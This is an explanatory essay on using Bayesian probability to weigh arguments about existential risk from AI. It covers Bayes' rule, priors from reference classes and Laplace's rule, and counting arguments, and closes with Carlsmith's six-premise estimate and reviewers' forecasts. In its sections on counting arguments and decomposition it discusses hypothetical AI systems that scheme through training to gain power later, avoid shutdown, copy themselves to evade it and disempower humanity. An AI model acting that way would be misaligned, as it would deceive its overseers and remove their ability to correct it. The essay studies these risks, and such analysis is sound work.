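# Bayesian Methods for Assessing Arguments About Future Risks from AI

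## The question and the rules of probability it needs

Bayesian methods use probability theory to express how strongly a person believes a claim and to revise that belief in light of new information. They are named after Thomas Bayes, the eighteenth-century English minister who worked out an early version of their central rule. Doctors use them to interpret test results, and forensic scientists use them to weigh DNA matches. Researchers and forecasters have also applied them to the question of whether artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. People who have studied that question have published estimates ranging from near zero to near certainty, based mostly on arguments about systems that do not yet exist.

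Suppose someone reads a careful argument about the risks of AI. Its premises are that companies will build AI systems that plan and act without supervision, that training will leave some of those systems with goals their makers never intended, and that nearly any goal is easier to reach for a system that has more resources and stays switched on. The conclusion is that systems with unintended goals would have reason to resist correction, and that capable enough ones would succeed. The reader can't find a mistake in the argument, and she can't test the conclusion because the only decisive experiment is the event she is worried about. She still has to decide how strongly to believe it.

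She has an argument, which is a set of reasons linking premises to a conclusion. Evidence is an observation that could have come out differently, such as whether a model switched off its own monitoring in a laboratory test. Both arguments and evidence can change a person's credence, which is their degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability between 0 and 1.

A small survey shows an argument doing so. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled a Harvard audience before and after an event with Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens extinction, then took questions for most of an hour. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their probability of catastrophe and 6 lowered it, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. AI systems did not change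 during the evening, though some listeners may have learned new facts or felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Still, it can be reasonable to change one's probability after hearing an argument, since anyone who has not worked out every consequence of their beliefs can learn from one. None of the ten self-described experts in the room raised their probability, which fits this explanation.

People differ a good deal in how much weight they give each kind of input. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading and debate. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* that the sceptics mostly found theoretical arguments unpersuasive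 but would change their minds if they saw real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. The concerned group put more trust in arguments with several steps.

### Conditional and total probability

Some analysts doubt that probability suits a subject where ignorance matters more than chance. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* makes this argument. Using probability requires only a few rules.

A conditional probability is a person's credence in one claim on the supposition that another is true. P(C | B) means the probability of C given B. The order of the two claims matters. For example, the probability that a company has built very powerful AI, given that AI has caused a catastrophe, may be close to 1, while the probability of catastrophe given powerful AI could be tiny.

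The law of total probability puts conditional probabilities back together:

P(C) = P(C | B) × P(B) + P(C | not B) × P(not B)

The probability of C is the chance of C in each case, multiplied by the chance of that case and summed over all the cases. The forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues collected show how this rule is useful. The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Both groups expected powerful AI, so doubt about its arrival doesn't explain the gap. The median probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group.

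If AI cannot cause a catastrophe without reaching that level, the second term is zero. Dividing P(C) by P(B) then gives P(C | B) = 0.20 / 0.88, or about 23%, for the concerned, and 0.0012 / 0.90, or about 0.13%, for the sceptics. These figures are rough, because group medians need not obey this arithmetic exactly. The two groups give similar probabilities for B, so practically all of their disagreement is about what happens once powerful AI exists.

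Setting the second term to zero was a choice, though, and people can make it without noticing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides existential outcomes into those that come through a civilization-scale disaster and those that don't. In the second kind, people might, for example, gradually hand decisions over to automated systems until they could no longer take them back. A calculation that covers only disasters implicitly gives outcomes of the second kind a probability of zero.

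### Bayes' rule

The prior is the credence a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the credence afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, one chance for against nine against. A University of Dundee page, *Bayes' rule*, gives the odds form:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

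The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

If a claim has a prior probability of 10% and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, or 1:3, which is a probability of 25%.

Counting gives the same answer. Say the claim is that AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century, and the evidence is a finding, by 2030, that an AI system can copy itself to other computers and evade shutdown. Suppose, for illustration, that this finding has a 60% chance if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds, the claim is true in 100, and 60 of those produce the finding. It is false in 900, and 180 of those produce the finding. So 240 worlds contain the finding, and the claim is true in 60 of them, or a quarter. If the tests had not produced the finding, the ratio would have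 been 40% (if the claim is true) to 80% (if it is false), or one half, and the credence would have dropped to about 5%.

The example also shows two mistakes people make. The first is to consider the 60% chance of the finding if the claim is true without comparing it with the chance if the claim is false. If the finding is just as likely in worlds that turn out fine, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the credence should not change, however alarming the finding is. The second is to assume that a likelihood ratio of 3 is enough to make a claim probable. It raises a credence of 1% to only about 3%.

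People can estimate the inputs to these sums in two ways. Taking the inside view means reasoning from a causal account of the case itself. For AI, that means working out how training shapes a system's goals, what a system with the wrong goals could do, and who could stop it. Taking the outside view means reasoning from how similar cases have turned out. For AI, that means looking at earlier technologies, or earlier predictions of disaster, and counting how often the worst happened. In practice people mix the two. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which is an outside view, but the concerned group also had a precedent, which was that the arrival of humans was often followed by the extinction of large mammals.

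### Fixing the claim

A probability means little until it is clear what event it refers to. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported an Anthropic safety researcher's estimate for the next ten years. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had warned that same month of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". These warnings concern different events, because the loss of control Christiano describes could happen without anyone dying.

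People in the field often compress all this into "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends very badly. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists some of the term's possible meanings: that AI kills us within 5–10 years, that it does so within 80–200 years, that we die shortly after someone builds human-level AI, or that we die shortly after someone builds superintelligence. It can also be unclear whether a person is reporting an inside-view estimate or a final credence that accounts for other people's opinions.

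A comment under King's essay gives an example of the resulting confusion. Alice and Bob both think AI will very probably take control away from humanity, and neither much expects it to kill everyone. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning loss of control. Bob takes the word to mean extinction, so he says his is 5% and adds that AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob thinks loss of control is unlikely, when he actually puts it at 95% and thinks AI is worth it anyway. They barely differ on the facts but differ enormously on whether loss of control is acceptable, which Alice can't tell from their p(doom) figures.

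The first step is to specify the outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three: extinction, in which no humans remain alive; irreversible collapse, in which survivors permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilization; and permanent disempowerment, in which people may be numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any real influence over the future. A disaster that killed billions would be none of these if the survivors could recover and remained in charge. Extinction is the hardest to argue for, because one must explain why nobody would survive anywhere.

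Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects the simple definition that counts only extinction, partly because humanity is bound to go extinct eventually. The question also needs a deadline for the same reason. Given unlimited time, the probability of extinction from some cause is practically 1, so a probability without a deadline can be both high and uninformative.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting tournament that put several versions of the question to the same people, so their answers show how much the outcome and the date matter. The median answers below are from 2022, so the levels are old, and the useful comparisons are along each row and between the two outcomes.

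| Outcome caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

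The experts' median probability of near-extinction by 2100 is a quarter of their median for mass death by the same date, and the superforecasters' is less than a fifth of theirs. The superforecasters' figure for near-extinction by 2050 is less than a tenth of their figure for 2100. Two superforecasters with identical views could therefore give 2% and 0.03% if one was estimating mass death by 2100 and the other near-extinction by 2050.

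The third thing to specify is the condition, meaning what the forecaster assumes about the world. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a table of published guesses, lists three 2019 estimates from the researcher Adam Gleave. He put the chance of AI causing a significant risk of harm at 60–70% without safety efforts, 30–40% with a middling amount, and 10–20% with the best efforts one could hope for. Quoting only one of these could make him look like an alarmist or an optimist. Each is a conditional probability, and combining them into one number with the law of total probability would also require his probability for each level of effort.

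Survey designers add and drop conditions too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked AI researchers how probable it was that "future AI advances" would wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of disempowerment. The median answer was 5%. Kestin and Soares used that question at Harvard but told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Before the talk, their audience's median answer fell in the 40–60% band. We can't attribute the whole difference to the added assumption, because these people had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they answered more than two years later. But the assumption does change the question, so someone who expects governments to step in could answer 5% to the first version and 50% to the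 second without contradiction.

Wording can also produce answers that violate the rules of probability. Grace and colleagues gave a second group of researchers a narrower version of the question, about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome. Losing control of AI is one way for AI advances to cause a catastrophe, so the narrower version can't have the higher probability. Yet its median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the original, and its mean was 19.4%, compared with 16.2%. Different people answered each version, but with 661 and 1,321 respondents the gap between the means is over two and a half standard errors, and the 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction. Presumably naming a mechanism made the catastrophe easier to picture. A third version, limited to the next 100 years, had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%, neither of which exceeds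 the original's.

A forecaster who has clearly defined the outcome may still divide it by cause. The essay *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* puts the chance of misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%, and the chance of people using AI to bring about extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%. Which figure to compare with another person's estimate depends on whether that estimate includes misuse. People can also give the same probability while picturing different outcomes. *Taboo p(doom)* describes two people with the same p(doom), one picturing humans "being stripped for their atoms" and the other a slow loss of power in which nobody dies and life may be very good. They would probably want different responses.

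A precise definition can exclude outcomes that matter. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted an outcome that a judge could check, so it defined existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. This excludes an AI takeover that leaves billions of people alive in a growing economy, though that would plainly be a permanent loss of control. Under this definition, the sceptics' median probability was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. When the organisers asked instead about more than 60% of humanity dying within five years, the medians rose to 1% and 32%. When they widened the outcome to include very low well-being and major falls in population, and extended the deadline to a thousand years, the medians were 30% and 40%, so a gap of more than a hundredfold had almost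 closed. Since the outcome and the deadline changed together, it is unclear which mattered more, but Rosenberg and colleagues did find a large disagreement about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

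## Choosing a starting probability

Bayes' rule can only revise an existing probability. Two people who agree about every piece of evidence can therefore reach very different probabilities if they started with very different ones. When the evidence is weak, the final probability may depend mostly on the starting one.

Before choosing a number, it helps to decide what information to base the prior on. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimates when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Since then she has received only annual reports on how many researchers and how much computing power the field was using, plus the news that AGI did not exist yet. She can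 use what she knows about how long ambitious research usually takes, but not impressions of the latest AI systems, which she hasn't seen. That information enters later, as evidence with its own likelihood ratio.

Distinguishing the prior from the updated probability helps prevent double counting. Suppose a person's prior for an existential catastrophe is 3.6%, and laboratory demonstrations of AI deception, with a likelihood ratio of 3, raise it to 10%. If she forgets that the 10% already reflects the demonstrations and applies the ratio again, she gets 25%. This is an easy mistake because few people remember exactly what they believed before they learned of a piece of evidence.

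A prior also has to give unlikely possibilities a probability above zero. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence can change the mind of someone who starts at 0%. Davidson's central estimate, for example, includes a 10% chance that AGI is impossible.

### Base rates from similar cases

One way to choose a prior is to find a reference class and count how often the outcome occurred in it. Superforecasters usually start this way. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) applies this method to superhuman AGI, using several classes of past events that its arrival might resemble. For each class, Freitas-Groff estimated how often the event led to extinction (or, for consumer products, to a serious defect), what share of the available resources the newcomer ended up controlling, or both. He then averaged the estimates within each class, giving less weight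 to those he found redundant or implausible. The table shows his averages for a 50-year period.

| Reference class | Extinction | Control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| New species much more capable than existing ones | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Other proposed extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | not estimated |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening or important | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
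| Consumer products with serious defects | 2.3% | not estimated |
| Governments and corporations | not estimated | 20% |

The extinction figures differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and each depends on further choices. The first row is an example. About half of all species of large land animals died out shortly after humans arrived, which suggests a base rate of 50%. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Dividing the 50% by eight gives an average of about 6% per great ape species, and dividing it by all 450 primate species gives 0.1%. The fossil record is the same in each case, and it can't show whether AGI is more like a human or more like a typical primate.

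Another problem is that humans took tens of thousands of years to do this damage. Freitas-Groff divides his weight evenly between two assumptions about AI's speed, though the even split doesn't come from a reference class. The first is that AI would fit an equivalent amount of thinking into 50 years. The second is that it would move no faster than a biological species, in which case the human-based rates drop to zero.

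Combining the classes, he gets a prior for AGI causing human extinction by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The ordinary mean is about 4%, and the geometric mean, which gives very small estimates much more influence, is about 0.03%. The choice of averaging method alone changes the answer by a factor of about a hundred.

His other range, 5% to 60%, is for AGI's control over the resources that humans control now. This is not a probability of catastrophe, because an AI system that ran 30% of the economy on its owners' instructions would count towards it even though humans would still be in control. The range also mixes shares of resources with the probability that a major invention transforms society. Freitas-Groff expects the risk of existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, to fall somewhere between his two ranges.

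Freitas-Groff's overall average includes the "AI systems so far" row, which draws on records of past AI incidents. Anyone who starts from that average should not update on the same incidents, because that would count them twice.

Critics of such exercises complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. A sceptic can choose asteroids or the many failed predictions of doom, and a worried person can choose the mammoths. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that laying them out shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. That seems right, but the weight each class deserves then depends largely on the inside view. Deciding how much the mammoths matter requires asking how AGI would differ from a new species. One difference is that humans design AGI, whereas mammoths had no influence on how humans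 developed.

### Counting the years without a catastrophe

An AI-caused existential catastrophe has never happened, so its observed base rate is zero, but this does not show that its probability is zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace developed a method for such cases, known as the rule of succession. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and started by assuming that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The resulting estimate equals the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

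After n trials without the event, the chance that the next trial also passes without it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For the trial after that, it is (n + 2)/(n + 3). When we multiply m of these fractions together, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one event in the next m trials is the remainder:

P(at least one event) = m / (n + m + 1)

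Suppose each year is a trial, and we start counting in 1956. By the end of 2026 there have been 70 years without an AI catastrophe, and 74 remain until the end of 2100. The probability of catastrophe by then is 74/145, or about 51%. If we instead start counting when the human species appeared, roughly 300,000 years ago, the probability is 74/300,075, or about 0.025%.

These answers differ by a factor of about two thousand, although both rest on the same observation and neither uses any fact about how AI works. The long count treats each year of the Stone Age as a year in which AI might have destroyed humanity but didn't. Humanity's survival through those years is some evidence about the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, but almost none about the risk from AI.

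The short count has a different fault, which is that it starts from a probability nobody would have defended. Laplace's rule gives an event a 50% chance of happening on the first trial, so a count that starts in 1956 implies a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe within one year and a 91% chance within ten. The estimate has since fallen because seventy years have passed without a catastrophe.

The rule also gives a 51% chance by 2100 to anything else that hasn't happened since 1956, including AI permanently removing all risk of existential catastrophe. This event and an existential catastrophe caused by AI can't both occur, because whichever came first would prevent the other, but the rule gives them probabilities that add up to 102%.

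### Semi-informative priors

Davidson met the same problem when he applied Laplace's rule to the arrival of AGI. Counting from 1956, it gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, but it also implied a 91% chance that researchers would have succeeded in their first ten years. If a trial was a month instead of a year, that figure rose to 99%. His solution was to keep the structure of the rule and make its hidden assumptions into four inputs that a person has to choose:

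- the start date, before which failures tell us little
- the definition of a trial, such as a year of calendar time or a year of one researcher's work
- the first-trial probability, meaning the chance of success on the first trial
- the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate

With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials becomes m/(N + n + m − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2.

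Choosing N takes most of the effort, and Davidson uses reference classes to do it. Scientific fields have often achieved their central ambitions, and the median time in his list of 11 successes was 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he suggests a conservative first-trial probability of 1/300, which implies a 25% chance of success within a century. Mathematicians have about a 1 in 170 chance of resolving a given notable open conjecture each year. Technologies that transform work and society are rare enough to suggest an upper limit of about 1 in 130. He calls all these arguments weak and settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value.

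A low first-trial probability removes the absurd optimism about the early years, but it doesn't solve the problem of the start date. One could argue that people have tried to automate their work since civilization began, so the count should start in 5000 BC. Davidson addresses this by weighting each year by its economic growth. Technology advanced very slowly in the ancient world, so an ancient year offered much less chance of an invention than a modern one. With this weighting, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 count as only 220 trials. The table shows how this affects the probability of AGI by 2036, as judged in 2020.

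| First-trial probability | From 1956 | From 5000 BC, all years equal | From 5000 BC, weighted by growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% | 0.23% | 5.3% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 0.22% | 4.0% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 0.22% | 2.7% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.20% | 1.2% |

At Davidson's central value, moving the start date changes the answer by a factor of 19 if all years count equally and by a factor of about 1.6 if years are weighted unequally. The choice of trial also matters. Counting researcher-years instead of calendar years raises the estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%, and counting computing power raises it to 15%, because both were growing fast and the coming years would contain more trials. Davidson averaged several versions and estimated 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with anything from 1% to 18% plausible for 2036.

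These priors make poor forecasts for a reader in 2026 because Davidson deliberately leaves out how close AI systems are to AGI, which he acknowledges some people will consider the most important evidence.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the method, calls the method "useless", arguing that AI research has no clear first trial and that such a trial would have no sensible probability. Davidson had anticipated the first objection, and argues that the method does not need trials because the same mathematics describes a spread of beliefs about how much total effort AGI will take. He also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades its results were within a factor of two of his simpler model's. This answers the objection about trials, but the first-trial probability remains a judgement.

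The method is harder to apply to catastrophe than to AGI. Putting N = 300 into the earlier calculation, counting from 1956, gives a 17% chance of catastrophe by 2100. But Davidson's 1/300 comes from fields where people were trying to build something and often succeeded. Nobody is trying to bring about an existential catastrophe, and there are no past human extinctions to estimate a rate from.

Freitas-Groff faced this difficulty with his class of threatening inventions. He used half a virtual success and half a virtual failure, which makes the estimated chance of extinction from the next invention 0.5/(n + 1) after n harmless ones. That estimate is about 6% if the history is divided into seven broad categories of invention, but about 0.6% if the same history is divided into 80 separate inventions. Because there are no extinctions to count, the estimate depends almost entirely on the virtual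 observations and on how finely one divides the past.

### The prior against an important century

Some people think a claim about catastrophe this century should start with a very low probability, because it implies that we live at an extraordinary time. Suppose humanity lasts a million years, or 10,000 centuries. If each century is equally likely to be the most important one, this century's chance is 1 in 10,000. The claim that AI will determine humanity's fate by 2100 would then need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 to reach even odds.

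Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied in a series of essays in 2021 that growth rates already show the present to be unusual. The world economy has recently grown by a few per cent a year. This can't continue for many more than 82 centuries, because growth of even 2% a year for that long would multiply the economy by about 10^70, more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. If the most important century is equally likely to be any of those 82, the prior for this one is about 1.2%, over a hundred times the earlier prior.

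Davidson's weights have a similar effect on the past. By his growth measure, the 64 years from 1956 to 2020 account for 23% of all trials since 5000 BC, although they make up less than 1% of the time.

The reply is a good objection to the 1-in-10,000 figure, which gives a century of rapid change the same probability as any other. But it doesn't show that the most important century will contain a catastrophe, since a century could matter just as much because AI went well, and growth could also slow down. The original argument is also weak as an argument against existential risk, because it assumes ten thousand centuries and therefore that no catastrophe cuts the series short.

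### Indifference and counting arguments

Laplace's starting point treats every possible chance of success as equally likely. This is an application of the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to each possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle requires a list of possibilities, and different lists can give different answers.

A forum post, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. We draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the edge, then draw a random straight line across the circle. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer depends on how we choose the line. It is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we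 choose the line's midpoint at random from inside the circle.

The same difficulty affects a common argument about AI goals. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether training will produce schemers, meaning AI systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. In the strict version of the counting argument, a system needs a fairly specific goal to behave well for its own sake, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour now will help it survive to pursue that goal. On this view, there are far more possible schemers than systems that behave well for its own sake, so training will probably produce a schemer.

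Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version of the counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless we know of a reason why training would avoid it. He put its probability at about 25% for goal-directed systems trained roughly as companies trained them in 2023, and said the number came from his gut.

When every possibility gets equal probability, the starting probability depends heavily on how the possibilities are listed. Carlsmith sorts AI systems into four types: schemers, systems that want what training rewards, systems that want the reward itself, and systems that picked up some other goal but aren't gaming their training. Giving the four types equal probability puts schemers at 25%, which matches his estimate only by coincidence. Giving equal probability to "schemer" and "not a schemer" puts schemers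 at 50%, and giving equal probability to all possible goals puts them at nearly 100%.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in the AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack the argument with a parody about a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. The number of functions that fit those examples perfectly has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of these functions give wrong answers to most other sums. Networks trained on this task do learn to add numbers they haven't seen, although counting functions would lead us to expect them to memorize the examples and fail on everything else. Such failures are possible, since Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that fitted their training data but did no better than chance on new data. These networks were often similar to the ones that ordinary training finds.

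Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming emerging on its own is perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody is a good reason to distrust the strict argument, but it can't justify an estimate that low. When an argument for a claim fails, we return to the probability we would have given the claim without it, and going lower requires evidence against the claim. Belrose and Pope do offer some evidence against scheming. For instance, neural networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply on a subtle sign that it could now escape. But they present this evidence only briefly, even though their estimate has to depend mostly on it.

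Carlsmith made a similar point in reply. Suppose we know only that Bob ate out on Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to think he probably ate Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that he went golfing last week, although the town has far more cinemas than golf courses. This shows that counting the options can mislead us about Bob, but it gives us little reason to be confident that he avoided the Chinese restaurants. For that we would need to know something about his taste in food, and Carlsmith said he would happily drop the counting argument if he had comparable knowledge about training.

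Several commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that the parody counts the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's internal settings, and far more combinations of settings produce a simple function than a complicated one. Counting combinations therefore correctly predicts that networks will find simple patterns such as addition. On this view, the likelihood of scheming depends on whether schemers are simpler than honest systems. One commenter suggested that they are simpler in one respect, since "have some goal or other" takes less specifying than "be helpful", but acknowledged that a deceiver also has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story.

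Another commenter pointed to an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an AI trained on a video game learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin, because the coin was always on the right in training. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training rounds was enough to fix this. The result is encouraging for ordinary mistakes, but a capable schemer would collect the coin in training wherever it was. Good behaviour in training would then be about as likely from a schemer as from an honest system, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1 and the conclusion would depend heavily on the prior.

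Counting arguments can also be mathematical. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that shuffling the rewards an agent gets from different situations produces at least as many versions that favour keeping options open as versions that favour closing them off. Shutdown closes off every option, so most versions favour avoiding it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the theorem but doubts that we can learn much from it about real systems.

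Suppose an agent will settle in whichever of ten states it values most, and one of the ten is shutdown. If each state is equally likely to be its favourite, 90% of agents avoid shutdown. Now suppose we replace shutdown with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a network of linked states that an agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has 91 states, making 100 in total, 91% of agents will go there. If this reasoning is sound, adding Dreamland is an easy way to make AI harmless. The objection that an agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same also weakens the original argument about shutdown, because it implies that the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want.

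*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* still argues that such arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how training works. The post's discussion compares training to evolution. Of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, presumably only a tiny fraction would give it legs. Evolution produced legs many times anyway, because it doesn't choose DNA at random. We don't know how hard it is to build a training process that favours safe goals as strongly as evolution favoured legs.

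Even a correct count of possible goals would not show how likely catastrophe is, because misaligned goals need not be catastrophic. Thorstad notes that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would technically be misaligned. In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith accepts that AI systems may well have strange motivations and considers this a real concern. He is less worried than Yudkowsky and Soares are in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because he thinks developers can avoid building systems that pursue long-term goals to extremes. If he is right, a person could put the chance of strange goals at 90% and still have a much lower prior for catastrophe.

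## Splitting an argument into conditional steps

Strange goals alone don't cause a catastrophe. Someone has to build and release systems that have them, and the systems have to win any struggle that follows. One way to turn such a story into a probability is decomposition, which means splitting a claim into steps and estimating each one on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. The chain rule then combines the estimates:

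P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The rule holds for any events and any number of steps, so a bad answer must come from the numbers people put into it. The conditions are the easiest part to get wrong. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The chance that it lands heads ten times in a row is 1/2, because after one head we know the other nine tosses will be heads. Someone who gave every toss its unconditional probability of 1/2 would get 1/1,024.

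### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) applied the chain rule to the worry that AI systems with the wrong objectives will take power from humanity by 2070. The report concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world accurate enough to represent what it would gain from power over people and its surroundings.

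Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true. The last column shows how many of 1,000 imaginary worlds are left after each step.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 650 |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 520 |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 208 |
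| High-impact failure: some deployed APS systems do seek power in such ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 135 |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 54 |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 51 |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%.

Carlsmith's 65% for high-impact failure assumes a world where safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look good, and where developers have strong reasons to go ahead. Without those conditions, a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI might seem unlikely. The remaining 35% mostly covers the chance that smaller accidents alert people in time, that limits on the systems' abilities limit the damage, or that companies and governments work hard enough to prevent such an expensive mistake. He gives disempowerment only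 40% because permanently losing control of the world is far worse than $1 trillion of damage, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

Carlsmith asks readers to hold these numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no reasons and no new figures for the premises, but fairly modest changes to them would bring the product above 10%. For example, raising the probabilities for alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 40% to 60% each brings it to 11.6%.

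A reader in 2026 might want to raise the feasibility figure. Setting it to 100% and leaving the other numbers unchanged gives 7.9%, but those numbers should probably change too. If APS systems arrive in the 2020s instead of the 2060s, people will have had less time to learn how to make them safe, and there will be more years before 2070 in which something could go wrong.

### How the reviewers' answers differed

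Open Philanthropy invited outside reviews and published twelve of them. The reviewers included the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace, the forecaster Eli Lifland, and people who work on AI risk, including Nate Soares, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ben Garfinkel and Neel Nanda. In its *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked them for rough subjective probabilities and acknowledged that some of the claims were imprecise.

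Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for reviews by superforecasters. Twenty-one superforecasters wrote reviews, first working alone and later questioning each other's views on a shared platform. The table gives the medians of their final forecasts, from May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewers' range | Reviewers' median | Superforecasters |
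|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 70% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% to 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 57.5% | 58% |
| High-impact failure | 65% | 10% to 95% | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | under 1% to 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 90% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | about 3% | 1% |

The rows for the premises leave out Soares's answers for the steps after feasibility, because he merged several of them. The catastrophe row also leaves out the answer of an anonymous reviewer who may have misread the question.

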